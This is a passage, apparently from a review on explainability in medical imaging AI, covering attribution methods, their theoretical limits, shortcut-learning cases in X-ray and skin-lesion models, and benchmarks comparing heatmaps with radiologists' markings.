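Low overlap therefore raises the probability of a shortcut from 0.30 to 0.50, which justifies further tests but is not enough to conclude that the model uses one. High overlap lowers the probability to 9/58 (about 0.16), so roughly one in six models with high overlap still uses a shortcut.

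How much an overlap score changes the probability of a shortcut depends on how much more often low overlap occurs with a shortcut than without one. If the attribution method highlights the lesion whatever the model does, or if the shortcut lies inside the marked region, low overlap is equally likely in both cases and the probability stays at 0.30. The score is much better evidence when the suspected cue lies well outside the marked region and the analyst has tried the method on models known to use that cue. If low overlap then occurs in 95% of models with the shortcut and 10% of those without it, a low score raises the probability to 0.80 and a high score lowers it to 0.02.

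Testing more photographs helps less than one might expect, because the attribution method can make the same error on each one. For example, a method that fails to highlight black pixels will fail to do so on every photograph. An analyst who found low overlap on ten photographs and applied the original 70-to-30 ratio ten times would put the probability of a shortcut above 0.999, but that calculation wrongly treats the ten results as independent.

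### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose every malignant lesion in a collection has an irregular border and a pen mark beside it, and no benign lesion has either. Let b be 1 if the border is irregular and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 if there is a pen mark and 0 otherwise. Three models each calculate a score from these features and answer "malignant" when the score exceeds 0.5.

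| Model | Score | Attribution to border | Attribution to pen mark | New malignant lesion, no pen mark | New benign lesion, pen mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | b | 1 | 0 | 1 (correct) | 0 (correct) |
| B | m | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| C | 0.4b + 0.6m | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) |

The attributions are for a malignant lesion from the original collection, with a baseline of b = 0 and m = 0. In that collection b always equals m, so the three models give identical scores to any given photograph, are all 100% accurate, and can't be distinguished by testing on photographs from the same source. In this case the attributions reveal a difference that accuracy can't, because the models depend on different things.

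If model B relied on uneven colour, another recognised sign of melanoma, instead of the pen mark, the scores and attributions would stay exactly the same. Model B would still have no overlap with an annotator's marking of the border, even though it was using a good sign. Whether its reason is right depends on what happens to colour and borders at the next clinic, and neither the attribution nor the marking contains that information.

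### What attributions cannot settle

Attributions are exact in this example because each model is a weighted sum. Neural networks are more complicated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the most popular attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at identifying how a network behaves near a given input. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and fills in the features left out of each combination with values from baseline data, usually the training set.

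The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the property described earlier for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline can be many inputs, with their outputs averaged.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the family of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes the analyst is asking about.

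Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the output changes when one feature varies a little around its present value, and uses only the attribution to decide. Let sensitivity be the test's lowest probability of detecting dependence in any model that has it, and specificity its lowest probability of clearing any model that does not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

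A coin toss has a 0.5 probability of detecting a dependent model and the same probability of clearing a non-dependent one. If a test detects each dependent model with a probability of at least 0.9, it clears some non-dependent models with a probability of no more than about 0.1.

The toy network used earlier to explain Integrated Gradients shows why. Its attribution was 1 at an input of 2, where its output had already stopped rising. A second network's output could rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 2, while a third's could rise to 2 at an input of 1 and then fall back to 1. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the total change in output, which is 1 for all three networks. But if these trends continue, increasing the input slightly above 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. A positive attribution therefore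 doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the output. An attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant either, since the output could rise and then return to its starting value.

An analyst who only wants to know how removing a pen mark entirely changes the model's output can avoid this problem by using the same photograph without the mark as the baseline. Completeness then guarantees that the attributions of the mark's pixels add up to that change. But the analyst could get the same number without attribution, by running the model on both photographs and subtracting one output from the other.

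The theorem is about worst cases, and ordinary training may not produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and an experiment. They prove that, under their conditions, the attribution for a model chosen at random from a family of very simple one-feature models has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied individual features to find out which ones affected the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than guessing on the three image datasets.

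The image results are less damaging to heatmaps than they seem, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature. People read heatmaps by region, and a method could be very poor at ranking single pixels but still identify the correct region. But Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so working with regions doesn't guarantee reliable results.

The gradient reliably shows how a model's output responds to extremely small changes in its input. If the model is a weighted sum of its features, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. In other cases, the analyst can change the feature many times and record the output, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a model depends on ten watermark pixels if changing them by 5% changes its output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000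 runs would detect this dependence more than 90% of the time and never report it in a model that lacks it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works for checking a suspected cue but not for searching a whole photograph.

Figures like 70% and 30% in the Bayesian calculation therefore have to come from experiments on similar models with similar cues.

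### Should human evidence be the standard?

Even a perfect attribution would not settle whether a model should use the same evidence as people. One argument that it should is accountability, since a doctor who recommends surgery on a model's advice ought to be able to give the patient a reason. Another is contestability, because the patient ought to be able to dispute that reason, perhaps with a second doctor's help. They can argue about visible evidence such as an irregular border, but not about a pattern that none of them can see. People also expect familiar evidence to be more robust, because doctors have used it with many patients and machines, whereas a network may have found its pattern in a single dataset.

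Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, present the main evidence that useful features can be invisible. They study adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people notice nothing, although a classifier changes its answer. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and E standing for the average over all images:

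- f is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- f is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where δ is any permitted small alteration, so that it still agrees after the most harmful one.

Non-robust features correlate with an image's label, but small, deliberate changes to the image can break that correlation. To test whether these features help with classification, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

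| New labels in training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The networks still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. They must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in real photographs.

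This is a problem for overlap measures, because annotators cannot mark such features. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect explanations to be both faithful and meaningful to humans as long as models rely on these features. They also warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations may hide features the model uses. They propose building human preferences into training as a remedy, so their result is not an argument for training models without limits on the evidence they use.

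A defender of the human standard can reply that the test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones, so a model that relies on shortcuts would pass too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into some that are entangled with patterns people would recognise and others that are artifacts of the dataset. If that is right, the features people cannot see include both good and bad evidence. People can also sometimes tell what a classifier is responding to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label at well above chance for most of the adversarial images. The 2020 paper calls for a theory of which features are artifacts, which seems more useful than a rule that accepts or rejects everything people cannot see.

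Medicine challenges the human standard more strongly, because the human reading may itself be deficient. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from knee X-rays how much knee pain patients reported. Radiologists normally grade such X-rays for arthritis on a five-level scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Among 1,295 patients who were not in the training data, the network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

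Black patients reported pain that was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points. On its own, that result would suggest that most of the gap came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. But adjusting for the network's score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so much of the pain that the grade left unexplained apparently had signs visible in the X-rays. Training a network only to reproduce the radiologists' grades would not have rewarded it for finding those signs.

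The network might have used a shortcut by inferring pain from race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* discusses evidence that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical scans. Pierson and colleagues checked for shortcuts and found that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race and income, and that it outperformed the standard grade within racial groups. They found no sign that it depended on image artifacts or on the clinic that recruited the patient. The score also predicted which patients would be in severe pain at later visits, even after they adjusted for the patients' initial pain.

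These checks are better evidence than overlap with a radiologist's marking would have been, because they compare the network with what patients experienced. Designing them also took medical knowledge, which supports Adebayo and colleagues' argument that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. Pierson and colleagues used human knowledge in training as well, making the network predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other known features alongside pain to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

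Accountability is still a good argument for human reasoning. Pierson and colleagues could not identify which features of the knee the network used, so a doctor could not explain the score to a patient. A supporter of the network might answer that the standard grade is easy to explain but leads doctors to tell some patients, wrongly, that their knees are not the problem, and it is hard to see why those patients would be better off with a mistake that can be explained.

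It is less clear how robust the results are. Pierson and colleagues used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American collection of knee images, and wrote that their findings needed testing in other populations. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of 33 related studies, found that 97% had trained on the same collection and only 27% had tested on outside data. In a commentary on the pain study, Gichoya and a co-author ask for images taken over time and linked to treatments and medications, to establish what a network's score adds. Such records could show whether patients with a mild grade but a high network score do better after surgery.

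## Reported cases of models that relied on the wrong cue

Pierson and colleagues had good reason to check their knee-pain network for shortcuts, because by 2021 researchers had already found several accurate models that relied on irrelevant cues. Whether a heatmap could have exposed those models depends partly on whether the cue has its own place in the image. A faithful heatmap will highlight the pixels of a pen mark. But the slight blur that one scanner gives every picture covers the whole image, and a biological trait that tends to accompany the one the model should detect may be visible only in the tissue that an expert would mark anyway.

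### A source tag and a blue border

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, the image collection Zhang and colleagues used for the pointing game. One was a neural network, and the other was an older model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small patches across a picture. Both did very well on test photographs of horses.

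The researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the parts of each earlier layer until every pixel has a share. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted mainly the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. People rarely look through all 9,963 photographs in the collection, and the tags had gone unnoticed.

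Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model could no longer recognise the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the model relied on the tag, as the heatmap had indicated. Accuracy must have dropped only to a limited extent without the tags, though, because four-fifths of the horse pictures never had one.

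The neural network also relied on the wrong cue for aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so software had padded the photographs at the edges, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this border as evidence of an aeroplane, and its output changed a lot when the researchers padded the pictures differently. The heatmaps highlighted the border, but the researchers overlooked it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only with spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can examine each group. An overlap score might have done better than inspection by eye, since the padding lies outside any box drawn around an aeroplane.

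Another of their examples is harder to call a fault. Heatmaps of a network that played a pinball video game showed that it ignored the flippers. Watching the game showed that the network instead moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball passed over the switch indefinitely. This was a good way to score in the video game, although a real table would register a tilt and end the turn.

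### Classifying skin lesions without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, looked for shortcuts by removing the evidence a dermatologist would use, rather than by using heatmaps. They used 872 photographs from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive. First they blacked out the lesion but left its silhouette. Next they covered the silhouette with a black box, which hid the border. Finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299-by-299 picture, which hid about 70% of the image and most information about the lesion's size. They trained and tested new networks on each version.

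They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Removing more of the evidence lowered the networks' AUC, but even with the largest box it stayed above 0.67, the AUC that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on complete photographs. With entirely black pictures the AUC was 0.50, as expected. The pattern persisted when the networks were trained on one collection and tested on the other, so the two collections may share a bias.

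The comparison with dermatologists makes the networks look better than they are. The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 photographs, and the Atlas contains many clear examples chosen for teaching. A simple checklist of visible features scores 0.917 on it. The largest lesions also needed boxes of more than 250 pixels, so the size of the box still provided some information about them. The skin around a lesion can also be legitimate evidence. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions that sun damage there is hard to judge from close-up photographs.

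Networks that never see a lesion have to use whatever is left, so this experiment shows that the photographs contain other cues, but not that a network trained on complete photographs would rely on them. Bissoto and colleagues suspected artifacts such as dark corners, ruler marks and gel bubbles, but did not establish which ones mattered. They found that adding expert maps of clinical features to the complete photographs did not improve performance, and that networks trained on the maps alone did worse than networks trained on healthy skin. These results suggest that learning what dermatologists look for does little to improve performance on these data, although the maps were not very detailed.

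The same paper on close-up images describes a model for distinguishing moles from melanomas that rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were surgical ink markings on the skin beside them. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared, dropped significantly. Because the ink lies outside the lesion, comparing a faithful heatmap with an outline of the lesion can reveal that a model is relying on it.

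### Recognising the hospital instead of the pneumonia

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

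The two training sites had very different patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. In the combined test set, these rates imply that about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other X-rays did. A model that ignored the lungs and simply ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore score

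AUC = ½ × (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861.

They also ran a subgroup test, evaluating the network on each hospital separately, because knowing the hospital is no help when every X-ray comes from the same one. The AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The network's 0.815 in Indiana was about the same as its result within Mount Sinai, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 shows that the 0.931 was inflated, not that the network did badly in Indiana.

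Zech and colleagues tested whether the shortcut also does harm elsewhere by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two sites.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
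| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on equal rates had the lowest internal test score of the five but did best in Indiana. Anyone choosing a network by internal score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the networks were using the hospital as a cue.

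Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token was not the only cue. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would still have left the network enough information. The heatmaps also came from the hospital network, so they were only indirect evidence of what the pneumonia network used.

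Restricting the data to one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

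DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that recent systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of illness. The systems seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the method of collecting training data, which they considered almost ideal for teaching a model shortcuts. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found that models were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but performed poorly on others. They suggested that the models could pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned.

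DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at an outside hospital is not enough. Zech and colleagues give an example that shows why. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect tubes instead. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the model could pass an external test and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet. A heatmap could reveal this problem when an external test does not, because the tube appears in a specific part of the image. Testing the model on patients without tubes would also work, but only if someone had already thought to check whether it relied on them.

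### Cues without a location

If the X-rays of sick patients are slightly sharper than the rest, a network can use the sharpness, which a heatmap can't highlight in any single place. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues with "detective" networks, each limited to one type of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A heatmap for a model trained on COVIDx might well follow the edges of the ribs and lungs, where sharpness is easiest to see, and this could reassure a radiologist even if the model relied on sharpness.

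Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose questions that a knee X-ray cannot answer, such as whether the patient avoids refried beans or beer. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, their network predicted bean avoidance with moderate accuracy, and the accompanying heatmaps were spurious. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers worked, cites differences in X-ray equipment and clinic markers as the kind of cue involved. Patients at different clinics may well eat different foods. The network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues had little success because the network learned others.

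No region of a knee image shows a dislike of beans, so an annotator has nothing to mark and an overlap score would be meaningless. We know that the heatmaps are spurious only because the prediction task is absurd. If the same network had predicted something that a knee might plausibly show, a heatmap centred on the joint could have been mistaken for a discovery, which is why Pierson and colleagues' checks on their pain score matter.

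Biological cues are the most difficult to separate from the right evidence. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering by Dawood, Minhas and colleagues. They examined models that predict a tumour's biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from microscope images of the tissue. Doctors use biomarkers to choose treatments and normally need a molecular test to find them. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer (The Pathologist, 2026).

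One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which errors build up in repetitive stretches of a tumour's DNA. A model can therefore predict the mutation by detecting MSI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 tumours with MSI have the mutation, compared with 5 of 100 without MSI. A model that detects MSI perfectly and uses no other information would have an AUC of about 0.78 over all 200 tumours. Within either group, it would give every tumour the same score, so its AUC would be 0.50. The Warwick team ran real tests within single groups, such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers, and accuracy fell substantially.

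A fall in performance within subgroups is good evidence that a model relied on the related trait, but the size of the fall matters. If the model stays well above chance, it has learned something beyond MSI. Part of the fall may also have a cause other than reliance on that trait, since high-grade tumours may look more alike and so be harder to tell apart.

Comparing heatmaps with human markings would be little help here. A pathologist would mark the tumour as the relevant tissue, and a model that relied on MSI or tumour grade would presumably find its evidence there too, so the high overlap would look like success. Unlike a source tag, these cues are relevant. Grade is a real property of the tumour, and pathologists already assess it from the same tissue. For some of the predictions, grade alone gave an accuracy of about 75%, while the AI systems achieved just over 80%. For those predictions,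 a hospital that bought such a system would gain about five percentage points of accuracy over using the grade its pathologists already assess. Patients whose mutation occurs without the features that usually accompany it would be the most likely to get the wrong answer.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

These cases don't show that most medical models rely on shortcuts. Researchers examined these models and datasets because they suspected a problem or came across one, and a check that finds nothing is less likely to become a paper. Even the Warwick study, which is much broader than a single case, covers one kind of prediction in four cancers.

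The number of heatmap inspections that missed a shortcut is even harder to estimate, because a miss becomes known only if someone later finds the cue by other means, as happened with the blue borders. Otherwise, the model counts as one that passed. Published cases therefore can't provide the rates needed for the Bayesian calculation in the previous section, though experiments with planted cues can provide some of them.

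### Searching the dataset before training a model

Most of these shortcuts were discovered after a model had been trained. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a method for finding likely shortcuts in a dataset before a model is trained on it. It runs two checks on each attribute the dataset records about its items, such as the patient's age or the size of the original image.

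The first is how much the attribute reveals about the correct label. Drenkow and colleagues call this utility and measure it by mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where A is the attribute, Y the label and H the entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for abstraction match. Suppose half the lesions in a dataset are malignant, and 80% of the malignant ones but only 20% of the benign ones have a pen mark. Before seeing whether there is a mark, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.72 bits, so the mark's utility is 0.28 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the figure for chance.

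The second question, which they call detectability, is whether a model could work out the attribute from the image. They train a network to predict the attribute and test it on images it has not seen. If the disease affects the image, they train separate networks for malignant and benign lesions. Otherwise a network could seem to detect an attribute such as the clinic when it was recognising cancer, which might be more common there.

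They applied this to ISIC 2019, a training set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, leaving out images with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

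Year, height and width have both the highest utility and the highest detectability. None of them corresponds to a location in the picture. They probably stand in for the camera or clinic. A network could recover the original height and width even though software had resized every image to the same dimensions. A developer who checked only for bias by age, sex and skin colour would have missed all three.

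To estimate how much performance a network could lose by relying on a cue of a given utility, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial marker that the network could always detect and varied how well it predicted the label. They then tested the networks on images in which the marker always indicated the wrong label. AUC fell by about 0.2 when the marker was as useful as year or image size. This is a worst case, because real attributes are not perfectly detectable and their relationship to the label would have to be completely reversed at a new clinic.

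The method also works on text and tables. In a dataset for predicting deaths in intensive care, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. An earlier version for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), checked its screening against hundreds of trained models and reliably identified almost invisible artifacts.

G-AUDIT flags possible shortcuts, and Drenkow and colleagues are clear that an expert still has to judge them. An easily visible sign of disease, for example, will rightly score highly on both measures. The audit also doesn't show whether a particular model uses an attribute. Drenkow and colleagues overstate its reach when they write that it would automatically have detected cases such as chest drains and watermarks on X-rays, because it can test only attributes that somebody has recorded. To catch the source tags in a set of horse photographs,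 it would need metadata with a column for them, and nobody would have thought to add one before heatmaps highlighted the corner of the images.

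## Heatmaps measured against experts' markings

Several teams have scored hundreds or thousands of heatmaps against experts' markings to measure how often the two agree, which single cases can't show. Most of this work uses chest X-rays, because radiologists have outlined or drawn boxes around the abnormalities in several large public collections.

### Radiologists as the benchmark

An overlap score has no natural pass mark, so CheXlocalize (2022), a set of radiologists' outlines for X-rays from Stanford Hospital, uses the score that other radiologists achieve. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on test X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and their outlines were scored against the first pair's in the same way as the heatmaps.

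The team tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The hit rate is the share of heatmaps whose highest point falls inside the outline, as in the pointing game but without the 15-pixel margin. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower.

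Grad-CAM's coarse grid may cause part of this shortfall, because on an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a block roughly 140 pixels across. Scores were worse for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings.

Support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes, show how hard such a score is to interpret. The network detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmaps' hit rate was only 0.355, compared with above 0.9 for the radiologists. The network may have recognised patients with tubes by something other than the tubes, or it may have used the tubes but the heatmap's grid was too coarse to trace anything so thin. The CheXlocalize team could not tell whether the networks or the heatmaps were at fault.

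For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. Consolidation often has blurry edges, so two careful people can draw quite different outlines, and a broad patch may overlap with one outline more than the other outline does. The higher IoU is therefore not good evidence that Grad-CAM identifies what radiologists consider relevant better than radiologists do. Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the radiologists at placing a single point inside any of the findings.

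Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, extended the comparison to three sites. They trained two networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and passes information between them. The two were about equally accurate on new NIH X-rays, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837. The table gives the hit rates of both networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps.

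| Findings | Number | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| Stanford, all marked findings | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| Stanford, findings with a human benchmark | 520 | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

The transformer's lower scores don't prove that it relied on worse evidence. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and its results for the transformer correlated poorly with those of LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other.

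### Why a location template is the right baseline

DenseNet-121's hit rate for enlarged hearts at the NIH was 0.964. For pleural thickening, which can occur at many places along the lining of the lungs, it was 0.053 in Hanoi. The heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a rule that always pointed at the middle of that area would also hit almost every enlarged heart.

A location template turns this idea into a baseline. For each finding and each pixel p, the analyst computes

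T(p) = (training cases whose marking includes p) / (all training cases with the finding)

and then scores the highest-valued pixels against each new patient's marking, as if they were a heatmap. The template contains no information about the new patient except which finding to look for. Whatever overlap it achieves is therefore available to a model that has learned only where disease usually lies.

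Suppose an X-ray has 100 pixels and a radiologist marks 20 of them. The heatmap, the template and a random selection also highlight 20 pixels each.

| | Typical patient | Atypical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap pixels inside the marking | 15 | 10 |
| Template pixels inside the marking | 16 | 2 |
| Random pixels inside the marking (expected) | 4 | 4 |
| IoU of the heatmap | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| IoU of the template | 0.67 | 0.05 |
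| IoU of a random selection with 4 pixels inside | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The heatmap for the typical patient seems excellent when compared with random pixels, but comparing it with the template gives no evidence that the model used anything specific to that patient. The lower score of 0.33 is much more informative, because only something in the image could have drawn the heatmap to an unusual place. If 90% of patients are typical, the heatmap averages 0.57 and the template 0.61, and an analyst who looked only at these averages would miss the cases in which the heatmap did follow the image.

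Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared models' heatmaps with radiologists' markings in an audit accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. According to The New Indian Express, the team, led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy, tested four vision-language models on thousands of public chest X-rays: three medical models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5) and one general model (LLaVA-1.5). The radiologists' markings came from three public datasets and an additional sample of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.

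MAIRA-2 had the highest overlap, followed by MedGemma and the two LLaVA models. But on typical cases, none of them located disease more accurately than templates built from averaged data, according to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed image-dependent localisation only on atypical cases, where the finding lay well away from its usual position.

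Because the models tied with the template on typical cases, high overlap on those cases isn't evidence that a model used the patient's own abnormality. For the two LLaVA models, the atypical cases don't provide such evidence either. The tie doesn't prove that the models ignored the X-rays, though, because a model that examined the heart would highlight the same area as the template.

The better models' scores are harder to interpret because localisation got worse when the team removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, told the newspaper that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap would result from the answer rather than show the evidence behind it, and its overlap with the experts' markings would reveal little about why the model gave that answer.

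*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) controls for the same problem differently, by moving the radiologist's box. On 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, the base version of MedGemma placed 3.7% of its attention inside the true boxes, 4.2% inside shifted boxes, 4.8% inside random boxes of the same size and 5.2% inside random boxes far away. So the attention fell on the abnormality slightly less than on other parts of the X-ray.

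The study also compared several attribution methods with the CheXlocalize outlines. No method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's attribution inside the outlines. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays did beat shuffled controls on every measure, so the X-rays and the measures are unlikely to explain the poor result. The attribution methods still could, because a method that works on a classifier may fail on a model that also processes text.

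Researchers can also skip attributions and ask the model where the disease is. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) did this with chest X-rays in *Beyond Diagnosis*. GPT-5 located findings correctly 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma 17.7%. A convolutional network built for the task reached 59.9% and radiologists 80.1%. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position in the body but struggled when the position varied, as it would if it relied on a template of typical locations. These scores measure whether a model can find the disease when asked, and a model could do that while basing its diagnosis on something else.

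### Heatmaps that accompany wrong answers

Hospital staff often see heatmaps when they decide whether to trust a prediction. To help with that decision, heatmaps should highlight the right anatomy more often when the prediction is correct than when it is wrong.

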